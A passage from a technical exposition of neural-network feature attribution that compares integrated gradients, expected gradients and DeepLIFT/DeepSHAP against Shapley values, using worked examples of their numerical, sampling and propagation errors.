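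Integrated gradients attributions can also jump when the input changes slightly. Lundstrom and colleagues proved that the method may fail to be Lipschitz in networks with ReLU or max functions. For $\max(x_1,x_2)$ with a zero baseline, it gives $(1.01,0)$ at $(1.01,1)$ and $(0,1.01)$ at $(1,1.01)$. The Shapley values change only from $(0.51,0.50)$ to $(0.50,0.51)$. Baseline Shapley values can't jump in a continuous network because they are fixed weighted sums of its outputs.

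Feng and colleagues, who work on model risk at the bank Wells Fargo, recommend baseline Shapley values for tabular data, mainly because this method also works for decision trees. They consider the differences between the methods in their simulations small enough that users can choose whichever is more convenient.

For hidden layers, the argument can favour integrated gradients over Shapley values. The AI safety organisation Apollo Research uses integrated gradients to measure how strongly one hidden layer affects the next. The axes used to describe a hidden layer are largely arbitrary, and rotating them changes the edge paths behind Shapley values but not the straight line used by integrated gradients. Apollo Research's *Interpretability* also argues that consistency under such rotations makes integrated gradients unique. Its proof sketch uses Friedman's theorem without the repair, so the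 uniqueness claim needs more work, although the point about rotation stands. One commenter questioned whether attributions should satisfy completeness at all, an objection that would count against both methods.

The baseline Shapley value is the correct target if an analyst wants to know what happens when features are replaced by their baseline values, and any departure from it is then an error. When the features are quantities that could sensibly be scaled down together, the Aumann–Shapley value is also a reasonable target.

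### Numerical error

Software usually replaces the integral with an average over $s$ points on the line, with one backward pass per point. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum of the attributions within 5 percent of $f(x)-f(b)$, but used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network. They recommend comparing the two values and adding points if they differ too much.

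The accuracy of the approximation depends on where the points lie as well as how many there are. The formula in the integrated gradients paper divides the line into equal steps and takes the gradient at the end of each. For $x_1x_2^2$ at $(1,1)$, 20 steps give attributions of about 0.359 and 0.718, which add up to 1.076 instead of 1. Taking the gradient at the middle of each step reduces the error in the total from 7.6 percent to about 0.06 percent with the same number of gradients.

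Attributions can sum to the correct total even when individual ones are inaccurate, because errors in different features can cancel. Using more integration points doesn't bring the result closer to the ordinary Shapley value, since the credit to $x_1$ converges to ⅓ and its Shapley value is ½. Averaging over a background set, as expected gradients does, also adds sampling noise.

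## What do expected gradients estimate, and how noisy is the estimate?

Averaging integrated gradients over a background set of 1,000 baselines, with 100 points on each line, takes 100,000 backward passes for a single explanation. Expected gradients estimates the same average from a random sample of those points, often a few hundred. Erion, Janizek and colleagues introduced the method in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), and a journal version followed in 2021. They wanted to calculate attributions at every step of a network's training, and even one baseline with the usual 20 to 300 gradients was too slow for that.

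### The estimator and its target

Expected gradients treats both the baseline $b$ and the position $t$ on the line as random:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x)=\mathbb{E}_{b\sim B,\;t\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-b_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(b+t(x-b)\bigr)\right].$$

Here $U(0,1)$ means that $t$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The algorithm follows directly from the formula.

1. Draw a baseline $b$ from the background set and a number $t$ between 0 and 1.
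2. Go a fraction $t$ of the way from $b$ to the explained input and calculate the gradient there with one backward pass.
3. Multiply each feature's gradient by its change from baseline, $x_i-b_i$.
4. Repeat with fresh draws and average the results.

For a fixed baseline, averaging over $t$ gives integrated gradients, which is the Aumann–Shapley value. Averaging over $b$ then gives the mean Aumann–Shapley value across the background set. The estimator is unbiased for that mean with any number of draws, but it is generally biased for the marginal Shapley value.

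We can list every possible draw for the one-unit network from the DeepSHAP example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ at $(2,1)$ with background rows $(0,2)$ and $(4,0)$. The unit stays off until $t=\tfrac23$ on the line from $(0,2)$, but it is always on along the line from $(4,0)$.

| Draw | Probability | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b=(4,0)$, any $t$ | ½ | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| $b=(0,2)$, $t<\tfrac23$ | ⅓ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
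| $b=(0,2)$, $t>\tfrac23$ | ⅙ | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| **Expected gradients** | | **−⅔** | **−⅓** | **−1** |
| Marginal Shapley value | | −¾ | −¼ | −1 |

More draws bring the estimate closer to $(-\tfrac23,-\tfrac13)$ but don't reduce its average difference from the marginal Shapley values. DeepSHAP with the Rescale rule also gives $(-\tfrac23,-\tfrac13)$, because Rescale and integrated gradients agree on a single ReLU unit.

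The total is −1 for both quantities. In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) present both definitions and note that the attributions under each sum to the prediction minus the average background prediction. Checking the total therefore can't show which of the two an analyst has estimated. Papers that use expected gradients often call the results SHAP values, which makes the two easy to confuse. In *Explainable deep learning reveals the physical mechanisms behind the turbulent kinetic energy*, Alcántara-Ávila, Cremades and colleagues (2026) describe the estimated quantity more precisely, as an extension of Shapley values to a game with infinitely many players.

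### Why the total is right only on average

No draw in the table sums to −1. By the chain rule, a single draw sums to the slope of the network's output along the line, $h_b'(t)$, where $h_b(t)=f(b+t(x-b))$. The slopes average to $f(x)-f(b)$ over the line, but any one of them can be far from that average. Erion and colleagues list completeness among the method's properties. It holds for the expected value, but a finite sample satisfies it only approximately.

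The variance of a single draw's sum has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{sum})=\mathrm{Var}_b\bigl[f(b)\bigr]+\mathbb{E}_b\bigl[\mathrm{Var}_t\,h_b'(t)\bigr].$$

One part of the noise comes from baselines having different predictions, and the other comes from the slope changing along each line. In the ReLU example these parts are 4 and 1, so most of the noise comes from the choice of baseline. For a linear model the slope never changes, but the estimate is still noisy if the baselines are drawn at random.

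With a single baseline, only the second part remains. For $x_1x_2^2$ at $(1,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, a draw at position $t$ gives $(t^2,2t^2)$, which sums to $3t^2$. The sum has mean 1 and standard deviation $\sqrt{0.8}\approx0.89$. Averaging $n$ independent draws divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt n$.

| Draws | Standard deviation, credit to $x_1$ | Standard deviation, total | Bias in $x_1$ against its Shapley value |
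|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.89 | −0.17 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.28 | −0.17 |
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.06 | −0.17 |
| 8,000 | 0.003 | 0.01 | −0.17 |

After four draws, the noise in the credit to $x_1$ is already smaller than its bias, which is the gap between ⅓ and ½. After 200 draws, the noise is about an eighth of the bias. Further draws therefore help little here if an analyst wants Shapley values, but they still help if the analyst wants the Aumann–Shapley value, because the total is typically off by 6 percent after 200 backward passes.

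The error in the total can also understate the error in individual attributions. For $x_1^2-x_2^2$ at $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline, a draw gives $(2t,-2t)$. Every draw sums to exactly 0, the correct total, but the credit to $x_1$ can be anywhere from 0 to 2. A better check is to keep the individual draws and calculate a standard error for each feature, which needs no extra backward passes. The resulting confidence interval is for the averaged Aumann–Shapley value and may exclude the Shapley value.

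### Reducing the variance

Suppose an analyst can afford $N$ gradients and takes $M$ independent points on each of $N/M$ randomly drawn lines. Write $V_b$ for the variance of a feature's integrated gradients across baselines and $V_t$ for the average variance along a line. The variance of the estimate is then

$$\frac{M\,V_b+V_t}{N}.$$

The variance is smallest when $M=1$, so each gradient should use a fresh baseline, as in the algorithm above. If the background set is small, using every row equally often is even better because it removes the $V_b$ part. In the ReLU example, this would eliminate four fifths of the variance of the total.

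The positions on the line can also be spread out with stratified sampling. *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) describes this general technique, which divides the range into separate regions, samples each one and combines the results. For expected gradients, this means cutting the line into $n$ equal intervals and drawing one $t$ from each. The estimate stays unbiased. For $x_1x_2^2$ with 200 draws, the standard deviation of the total falls from 0.06 to about 0.0004. The gain is smaller in a ReLU network, where the slope jumps at every kink. Stratifying $t$ also does not reduce the noise from the baselines.

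Stratification has helped in a related problem, estimating how much each training example influences a given query, which is useful for selecting fine-tuning data. *Variance Reduction for Gradients from Diffusion Teachers* (2026) averaged gradients over random times to make this estimate, and stratified those times. At budgets of 64 to 256 gradients, stratifying helped more than doubling the number of independent draws.

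Another option is to pair each $t$ with $1-t$. For $x_1x_2^2$ this cuts the variance eightfold for the same number of gradients, because a steep slope near the input offsets a shallow one near the baseline. If the slope instead peaks at the midpoint of the line and is symmetric about it, both points give the same value and the second gradient adds no information. *Generalizing Stochastic Smoothing for Differentiation and Gradient Estimation* (2024) found that this kind of pairing generally performed poorly compared with other variance-reduction techniques, although its experiments were on smoothed gradients, not attributions.

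### What added noise changes

Some software can add Gaussian noise to the explained input before each draw. The aim is a smoother explanation, but the noise also changes the quantity being estimated. The attributions now average over many slightly different inputs, and their expected sum is

$$\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\bigl[f(x+\varepsilon)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}_b\bigl[f(b)\bigr].$$

This differs from the original total unless the noise leaves the average prediction unchanged. Taking more draws doesn't remove the difference.

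Smoothing can help where integrated gradients attributions change abruptly, as they do for $\max(x_1,x_2)$ near $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline. At $(1.01,1)$, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 changes the expected attributions from $(1.01,0)$ to about $(0.56,0.50)$. These are much closer to the Shapley values, $(0.51,0.50)$, but they sum to 1.06 rather than the prediction of 1.01. Smoothing does not generally move attributions towards Shapley values, though. For $x_1x_2^2$ with a zero baseline, $x_2$ gets twice as much credit as $x_1$ at any noise level, while Shapley values split the credit equally.

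### Erion and colleagues' benchmark

To decide how many draws to use, Erion and colleagues explained all 1,000 rows of Corgroups60, a simulated dataset with 60 features in correlated groups. They compared smaller samples with a run that used 1,000 background draws, and found that the attributions had largely settled by 100 to 200 draws. This comparison measures only sampling noise, because the reference run estimates the same quantity. The case is also easy because the simulated outcome is a linear function of the features, so the slope of a well-fitted network should change little along a line.

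They then used 200 draws to compare expected gradients with integrated gradients, plain gradients and random scores on a benchmark of 18 metrics. Each metric masks features in the order an attribution method ranks them and measures the change in the model's output or accuracy. The metrics differ in whether they keep or remove the top features, whether they rank by positive, negative or absolute attribution, and whether they fill masked features with means, resampled values or imputed ones. The model was trained on 900 rows and tested on 100.

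Expected gradients scored highest on 17 of the 18 metrics, usually by a small margin over integrated gradients. On the metric that keeps the most positive features and replaces the rest with their means, expected gradients scored 3.731, integrated gradients 3.667 and plain gradients 0.096. On a second dataset with independent features, expected gradients was best or tied for best on all 18 metrics.

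Erion and colleagues report a p-value of 0.00007 for the first dataset, which is the chance of getting at least 17 heads in 18 tosses of a fair coin. The test therefore treats the metrics as independent, but they all score the same attributions of the same model, so the p-value overstates the evidence for a consistent advantage. The benchmark also can't show which kind of Shapley value is better, because the Aumann–Shapley and marginal Shapley values are equal for a linear model.

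### Attributions as a training penalty

The main purpose of expected gradients was to train networks whose attributions have some desired property. Erion and colleagues call such a requirement an attribution prior. They add a penalty $\Omega$ on the attributions $\Phi$ to the ordinary training loss $\mathcal L$:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathcal{L}(\theta)+\lambda\,\Omega\bigl(\Phi(\theta)\bigr),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Training already averages over many small batches of data, so a rough attribution at each step can be enough. Erion and colleagues used a single draw per example in their image experiments, taking the baseline from elsewhere in the same batch. By comparison, they cite earlier work in which penalising integrated gradients made training up to 30 times slower.

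The averaging does not make the penalty unbiased. If the penalty squares an attribution, for example, its expected value is the square of the exact attribution plus the sampling variance. Training with few draws therefore also discourages gradients that vary along the line or between baselines. This may be desirable, but it differs from penalizing the exact attributions.

For images, the penalty was the difference in attribution between neighbouring pixels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the penalised network was more than twice as accurate as the ordinary one on very noisy test images, but the penalty lowered accuracy on clean images from 93 to 85 percent. With a weaker penalty, clean accuracy fell only to 92.5 percent, but the gain in robustness was small and a penalty on plain gradients did about as well. Results on handwritten digits were similar at the stricter setting.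 On the much larger ImageNet, one extra epoch of training with the penalty made attribution maps clearer and lowered accuracy from 70.9 to 69.9 percent.

The medical experiments are better evidence for using expected gradients rather than plain gradients. In one, a neural network used gene activity to predict how leukaemia samples would respond to drugs, with data covering 218 patients and 145 drugs. The penalty encouraged genes that interact in a known biological network to have similar attributions. Over 10 retrainings, the penalised model predicted the responses of new patients significantly better than an unpenalised one. Replacing the biological network with a random one removed the benefit, as did applying the penalty to plain gradients. The penalised model's most important genes also matched about 155 known biological pathways, compared with two for the unpenalised model, but the penalty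 makes such matches likely because it spreads credit among related genes.

The other experiment predicted ten-year survival from 35 medical variables. Erion and colleagues trained networks on only 100 patients, repeated this 200 times with new samples from a survey of 13,000, and used a penalty that favoured concentrating attribution on a few variables. The resulting networks were more accurate and relied on fewer variables than those trained with the standard penalties on weights or penalties on gradients. The two studies are good evidence that expected gradients can be a useful training signal, but they don't measure how close the attributions from expected gradients are to Shapley values.

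### Convergence in scientific use

Fluid mechanics is a demanding application because every point in a simulated flow is a feature. In *What explainable deep learning reveals about wall-bounded turbulence* (2026), Reverte-Badillo, Cremades and colleagues studied networks that forecast turbulent flow in a channel a short time ahead. The smaller simulation has 22 million grid points with three velocity components each, or about 67 million features. The attributions explain the network's squared forecasting error, not the forecast itself. Reverte-Badillo and colleagues use one baseline, a flow without turbulent fluctuations, and 200 random points on the line between it and the input. As they note, this is integrated gradients with random sampling, so all of the sampling noise comes from $t$.

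They reused attributions from earlier work on the same flows, *Classically studied coherent structures only paint a partial picture of wall-bounded turbulence* (2024). In it, Cremades, Hoyas and Vinuesa warned that the method produces spatial noise. Their simulated channel wraps around at its ends and sides, so shifting the flow doesn't affect the physics. They calculated the attributions for 10 shifted copies and averaged them, which reduces the noise but doesn't by itself show how much is left.

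Reverte-Badillo and colleagues then selected the grid points with the largest absolute attributions. In the layer near the wall, over 90 percent of the selected fluid belonged to structures that turbulence researchers already recognised, and the rest underwent more unusual changes in velocity. They calculated confidence intervals by resampling blocks of 120 consecutive flow fields, which accounts for variation in the flow over time but can't correct a bias in the selection. Noise increases the expected absolute value of an attribution, so a point with a noisy attribution is more likely to be selected.

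In *X-CAL*, Sanchis-Agudo, Cremades and colleagues (2026) compressed the flow around a square obstacle into three variables and attributed each variable to the velocities that determined it. They used 7,000 flow fields as baselines and evenly spaced points on each line, and they state that completeness holds in expectation. Their estimator differs slightly from the one that uses random points, although they describe the two as the same. Their formula takes the gradient at the end of each step, which causes a systematic error that more baselines can't remove.

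The most direct check comes from a smaller industrial problem with 22 features. In *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation*, Darm, Alpturk and colleagues (2026) explained why an optimiser for an ore-grinding machine changed its recommended pressure and speed between two operating points. The attributions were stable with only two or three points on the line between them. Darm and colleagues also compared the attributions with those from Kernel SHAP, which estimates ordinary Shapley values, using 1,000 samples for each of 72 pairs of operating points. The correlation exceeded 0.99 for every single-valued feature except one that had no effect on pressure, and the gradient method was over 40 times faster. Correlation would miss an error that scaled all the attributions equally, but the average attributions for the 20 features describing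 particle size were also nearly identical. The two methods should agree this closely if the optimiser's response is nearly linear between the two operating points, and the stability with two or three gradients suggests that it is.

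## When are the approximations exact, and where does the error come from?

An attribution can be wrong because it accurately estimates the Shapley values of the wrong game, such as one that treats dependent features as independent, or because its estimate for the right game is inaccurate. Chen and colleagues organise their survey of 24 algorithms around the two corresponding choices, how to remove features and how to estimate the Shapley values. They class DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP as having bias but no variance. Repeating the calculation with the same baselines gives the same errors, so stable results are not evidence of accuracy.

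### Two steps away from the conditional expectation

The 2017 SHAP paper defined its target by a conditional expectation and then simplified it twice:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]
&\approx \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr] &&\text{(independent features)}\\
&\approx f\bigl(x_S,\mathbb{E}[X_{\bar S}]\bigr) &&\text{(linear model)}.
\end{aligned}$$

The first assumption turns the conditional game into the marginal one, and the second replaces the average prediction with the prediction at the average input. Lundberg and Lee called both assumptions optional, but Deep SHAP as they described it needed both.

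The first step ignores only the dependence between present and absent features. It keeps the dependence among the absent ones, because their values come from the same background row. Sundararajan and Najmi show the difference this makes with the model $x_1x_2$ and data in which both features are 0 half the time and both are 1 half the time. The average prediction is ½. If each feature came from its own independent draw, the average would be ¼, and attributions for the input $(1,1)$ would have to sum to ¾ instead of ½. The prediction at the average input, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, is also ¼.

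Later methods avoid one of the two assumptions. Averaging over a background set removed the linearity assumption from DeepSHAP, and expected gradients never used it. Correlated Linear SHAP, which Chen and colleagues describe in their survey, removes the independence assumption for linear models by modeling the features as jointly Gaussian. The linearity assumption introduces no error for these models.

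| Method | Assumes independence | Uses the average input | Other sources of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SHAP | yes | yes, harmlessly | none |
| Deep SHAP, 2017 | yes | yes | local rules, chain rule |
| DeepSHAP with a background set | yes | no | local rules, chain rule |
| Expected gradients | yes | no | straight-line path, sampling |
| Correlated Linear SHAP | no | yes, harmlessly | Gaussian assumption, sampling |

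Assuming that features are independent introduces error only if the analyst wants conditional rather than marginal Shapley values.

### Why better propagation cannot repair dependence

A linear model separates the two kinds of error because propagation is exact on it. *RelShap* (2026) considers the model $\alpha x_1+\beta x_2$ when $x_2$ is calculated from $x_1$. Knowing $x_1$ then determines $x_2$, and half the credit that the marginal game gives to $x_2$ moves to $x_1$. Suppose both weights are 1, $x_1$ is 2 above its mean and $x_2$ is 1 above its mean. DeepSHAP returns the exact marginal values, $(2,1)$, but the values that account for the dependence are $(2.5,0.5)$. Refining DeepSHAP's rules could not remove this half-unit difference, because they already compute the marginal values exactly.

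Conditional Shapley values can give credit to features that the model ignores. Chen and colleagues mention a mortality model that did not use body mass index. Its conditional Shapley values still gave body mass index high importance, because it was correlated with arm circumference and systolic blood pressure, which the model did use. In a neural network, every backward pass gives an ignored feature zero credit, whichever rule handles the nonlinearities, because the feature has no effective connection to the output.

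The background set contains information about dependence between features, but DeepSHAP processes one row at a time and then averages the results. A conditional expectation needs different rows, or different weights on them, for each coalition. Chen and colleagues suggest that their clustered backgrounds may produce fewer unrealistic hybrids, but the values within a cluster are still marginal.

Estimating conditional Shapley values requires a model of the data, or of the network's output when features are missing. The *shapr* (2025) software package offers many such estimators, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses networks pretrained on many tables. One can also train a second network to predict the first one's output from random subsets of the features. In 2022, Chen and colleagues knew of no method that used a deep network's structure to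 estimate conditional values.

These estimators also have errors, which are hard to measure because nobody knows the true conditional expectations outside simple synthetic data. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that shapr does not provide confidence intervals with established coverage. Such intervals are difficult to obtain because the calculation depends on a conditional distribution for every coalition rather than on a single regression. Dropping DeepSHAP's independence assumption therefore replaces a known discrepancy with an uncertain one, which can be worthwhile when features are strongly dependent and the question is about the information that features carry.

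### When propagation is exact

From here on, the target is the baseline Shapley value, and any difference from it is estimation error. If a method is exact for every baseline in a background set, its average over those baselines is also exact for the marginal Shapley value.

For a linear network, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients both give exact Shapley values. DeepLIFT's chain rule multiplies the weights of successive layers into one overall weight $w_i$ per feature, so each feature's contribution is $w_i(x_i-b_i)$, which is its Shapley value. Integrated gradients gives the same result because it multiplies $x_i-b_i$ by a gradient that equals $w_i$ everywhere.

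The $2^n$ hybrid inputs that define the Shapley game are the corners of a box in which every feature lies between its baseline value and its value in the explained input. If each ReLU unit is either on at every corner or off at every corner, the network is affine over the whole box, so both methods are exact.

1. A first-layer unit's weighted sum is linear in the features, so its value anywhere in the box lies between its lowest and highest corner values. A unit that is on at every corner is on throughout the box, and likewise for a unit that is off.
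2. The outputs of the first layer are therefore linear across the box. This makes the second layer's weighted sums linear as well, and the same argument carries through to the output.
3. On the box, the network equals $w_0+\sum_i w_ix_i$ for some fixed weights. Feature $i$'s Shapley value is therefore $w_i(x_i-b_i)$, as for any linear model.
4. Rescale compares two of the corners, so each multiplier equals the unit's fixed slope of 1 or 0, and the chain rule gives $w_i$. Integrated gradients averages a gradient that equals $w_i$ along the whole line.

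Rescale can be wrong even when a unit is in the same state in the baseline run and the explained run. When the explained input is $(3,3)$, the earlier example $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2-1)$ is off in both runs but on when only $x_1$ has changed, and Rescale misses this effect.

RevealCancel has no such guarantee in deeper layers, even though it is often closer to the Shapley value. Take

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)+\tfrac12\bigr)$$

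at $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline. On the box this is just $x_2+\tfrac12$, so the exact values are $(0,1)$, and Rescale finds them. RevealCancel treats the two inner units as opposing players and evaluates the outer unit with only the negative one present, where its weighted sum is −½. No coalition of features produces that value. The result is $(\tfrac18,\tfrac78)$.

Units can also switch on and off without causing error if each one depends on a single feature. All of a unit's change in output then belongs to that feature, and completeness ensures that Rescale assigns it there. Rescale can err only if some unit both combines several features and switches on or off among the coalitions. This will nearly always happen in a trained network with thousands of units and a background set of very different examples. The absence of such units is more realistic when the baseline is close to the explained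 input.

### An error inside one unit

One unit with a threshold is enough to produce an error:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-2),\qquad x=(2,\,0.5),\quad b=(0,0).$$

The weighted sum is −2 with both features absent, 0 with only $x_1$ present, −1.5 with only $x_2$ present, and 0.5 with both. The output is therefore 0 unless both features are present. The feature added last contributes 0.5, and each feature is last in half of the orderings, so each has an exact Shapley value of 0.25.

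Rescale divides the change in output, 0.5, by the change in the weighted sum, 2.5, to get a multiplier of 0.2. The contributions are $2\times0.2=0.4$ and $0.5\times0.2=0.1$. RevealCancel gives the same contributions because both inputs to the sum are positive and form one group. Integrated gradients always matches Rescale on a single ReLU unit, so it also gives $(0.4,0.1)$.

All three methods divide the output in proportion to how much each feature adds to the unit's input. The Shapley value divides it equally here, because both features were needed to cross the threshold. Raising $x_1$ while holding $x_2$ at 0.5 shows how the discrepancy changes.

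| $x_1$ | Output | Exact values | All three methods | Error in $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.40, 0.10) | −0.15 |
| 3.5 | 2 | (1.75, 0.25) | (1.75, 0.25) | 0 |
| 9.5 | 8 | (7.75, 0.25) | (7.60, 0.40) | +0.15 |

In the middle row the methods happen to be exact even though the unit switches. In the last row the error changes sign, so no constant correction factor would remove it. Errors of opposite sign can partly cancel when DeepSHAP averages over baselines or when many units feed the same output, but this is not guaranteed.

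### An error between units

The chain rule adds an error that depends on how the network is wired. Sundararajan and colleagues built the two networks that appeared earlier as a case against DeepLIFT:

$$A=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr),\qquad
B=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr).$$

The two networks compute the same function because their inner expressions differ only when $x_1$ is below 1, where both networks output 0. At $(3,1)$ with a zero baseline, the output is 2 with only $x_1$ present, 0 with only $x_2$, and 1 with both, so the exact Shapley values are $(1.5,-0.5)$.

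| Step under Rescale | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier of the inner unit for $x_1$ | $3/3=1$ | $2/3$ |
| Multiplier of the inner unit for $x_2$ | $1/1=1$ | $1/1=1$ |
| Outer unit's weighted sum | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Multiplier of the outer unit | ½ | 1 |
| **Attributions** | **(1.5, −0.5)** | **(2, −1)** |

In network B, the threshold is in the inner unit, and the outer unit has a slope of 1 in both runs. Rescale therefore treats the outer unit as linear, although $x_2$ alone would lower its weighted sum to −1. Computing exact Shapley values for the outer unit, with the two inner units as players, gives $(1.5,-0.5)$ in both networks. A better rule for single units would therefore fix the attributions for this pair of networks.

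Sundararajan and Najmi objected that attributions can depend on how a function is broken into pieces, even when every piece is solved exactly. In their example, the credit for the three-factor product depends on how the factors are grouped, although the rule for each two-factor product is exact. The same happens with ordinary ReLU units. The three networks below have identical outputs whenever the features lie between 0 and 1, and the table gives their attributions at $(1,1,1)$ with a zero baseline.

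| Network | DeepLIFT, Rescale | Exact values |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)+x_3-1\bigr)$ | (¼, ¼, ½) | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(x_1+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2+x_3-1)-1\bigr)$ | (½, ¼, ¼) | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$ | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) |

Rescale gives the exact Shapley values for each individual unit here. In the first network, the outer unit needs both of its inputs, so each gets ½. The inner unit also needs both of its own inputs, so they split its ½ equally. The error comes from using the chain rule to combine these values.

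The orders in which the features arrive explain why. The output is 1 only when all three features are present, so the last to arrive gets all the credit. The three features can arrive in six orders, and each comes last in two of them. The first network's outer unit receives only the inner unit's output, which combines $x_1$ and $x_2$ into a single player. This leaves out the two orders in which $x_3$ arrives between them. Of the four remaining orders, $x_3$ comes last in two, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ in one each, which gives (¼, ¼, ½). When a hidden unit takes intermediate values as its features arrive, the chain rule makes a further approximation by dividing credit in proportion to each feature's contribution to that unit.

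Ordinary derivatives don't have this problem, because the effects of infinitesimal changes add up regardless of order. Integrated gradients applies the chain rule only to derivatives, so it gives ⅓ each for all three networks. Its error comes entirely from its straight-line path.

### How each method divides an interaction

These errors all concern credit that several features earn jointly. The Harsanyi dividend, a quantity from game theory, measures that joint part for a set of features $S$:

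$$H(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v_b(T).$$

For two features, the dividend is the output with both present, minus the outputs with each present alone, plus the output with neither. Each feature's Shapley value is its solo effect plus an equal share of every dividend that involves it. In the threshold example, the solo effects are 0 and the dividend is 0.5, which the Shapley value splits 50:50 and Rescale splits 80:20. For networks A and B, the solo effects are 2 and 0 and the dividend is −1. Rescale splits this dividend equally in network A but assigns all of it to $x_2$ in network B.

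Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, extend this kind of accounting to fourteen methods. They expand the model around the baseline into a Taylor series, a sum of terms such as $c\,(x_1-b_1)^2(x_2-b_2)$. A term with one feature is an independent effect, and a term with several is an interaction. They prove that the terms involving exactly the features in $S$ add up to $H(S)$. Each attribution method then amounts to a way of dividing the terms among the features.

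| Method | How it divides an interaction term |
|---|---|
| Shapley value | equally among the features in the term |
| Integrated gradients | in proportion to their exponents |
| Expected gradients | in proportion to their exponents, averaged over baselines |
| Removing one feature at a time | the whole term to every feature in it |
| Gradient times input; LRP with the epsilon rule on ReLU networks | not at all |
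| LRP with the alpha-beta rule | partly to features outside the term |
| Rescale, within one layer | in proportion to exponents |
| RevealCancel, within one layer | half to the positive group and half to the negative, if the term spans both; by exponents within a group |
| Deep SHAP, within one layer solved exactly | equally |

An example from the literature is a scene classifier that scores a study room as $3\,x_{\text{book}}+2\,x_{\text{desk}}x_{\text{lamp}}x_{\text{book}}$, where each variable is 1 if the object is present and 0 otherwise. With all three present, the score is 5. The Shapley values are $3\tfrac23$ for the book and $\tfrac23$ each for the desk and lamp. Removing only the book lowers the score by 5, and removing only the desk or only the lamp lowers it by 2. These three drops sum to 9 because the interaction is counted three times.

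Deng and colleagues derive the last three rows of the table for one layer at a time, but in the three-feature networks above, equal division within each layer doesn't produce equal division overall. The Deep SHAP row also assumes that a weighted sum and its nonlinearity are solved together exactly, which takes exponential time in the number of inputs. DeepSHAP with the Rescale rule belongs in the Rescale row.

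The exponents reveal when the methods nearly agree. A second-order interaction such as $(x_1-b_1)(x_2-b_2)$ has equal exponents, so both rules split it in half. Disagreement starts with third-order terms. For one smooth unit $g$ whose weighted sum receives changes $u_1$ and $u_2$ from two features, the leading difference in the first feature's credit is

$$\text{Rescale}-\text{Shapley}\;\approx\;\frac{g'''(z^0)}{12}\,u_1u_2\,(u_1-u_2).$$

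The difference vanishes when the two features have equal effects. As with $x_1x_2^2$ earlier, halving both changes divides the difference by eight. These derivatives don't exist at a ReLU's kink, so Deng and colleagues suggest treating the ReLU as the limit of a smooth softplus. Dividends don't require derivatives, so they are available for any network.

Deng and colleagues checked seven of their formulas numerically on a polynomial and on a small sigmoid network trained on handwritten digits. The predicted attributions were within 3 percent of the actual ones in every case. But the team calculated only first- and second-order terms, where the formulas for integrated gradients and the Shapley value are identical, and placed the baseline at a random perturbation of the input. The experiment therefore can't confirm that the two rules differ; the evidence for that is the proofs. The team did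 not test the propagation methods.

They also propose three principles for a faithful attribution: it should cover nearly all the terms, assign no part of a term to features outside it, and distribute each term in full. The Shapley value, integrated gradients and Rescale satisfy all three, although their attributions can differ. The principles rule out double counting and lost credit but don't specify how to divide an interaction among the features in it.

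### Why completeness gives no warning

Let $a_i$ be a method's attribution to feature $i$ and $\phi_i$ its exact Shapley value. If both sets of attributions satisfy completeness, then

$$\sum_i(a_i-\phi_i)=\bigl[f(x)-f(b)\bigr]-\bigl[f(x)-f(b)\bigr]=0.$$

The errors always sum to zero, however large they are. In the threshold example they are +0.15 and −0.15, and in network B they are +0.5 and −0.5. Completeness is a single equation in the $n$ attributions, so it leaves $n-1$ of them undetermined. A rule that gave the whole change in output to the first feature would satisfy it.

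Propagation methods produce attributions that sum to the network's change in output by construction, because the chain rule preserves this property, called completeness, however each component divides its own change in output among its inputs. Failing the SHAP library's additivity check therefore points to a bug or an unsupported operation, but passing it does not rule out any of the errors above.

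Adjusting the total doesn't help either. A standard correction for methods that miss completeness, described in Chen and colleagues' survey, divides the gap $G$ between the actual and required totals equally among all $n$ features. This reduces the sum of squared errors, measured against the exact Shapley values, by $G^2/n$. For DeepSHAP and exactly computed integrated gradients, $G$ is already zero, so the correction changes nothing. Finding the remaining error requires the network's outputs for coalitions between the empty one and the full one, which the total doesn't include.

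## What do the SHAP library and similar packages compute?

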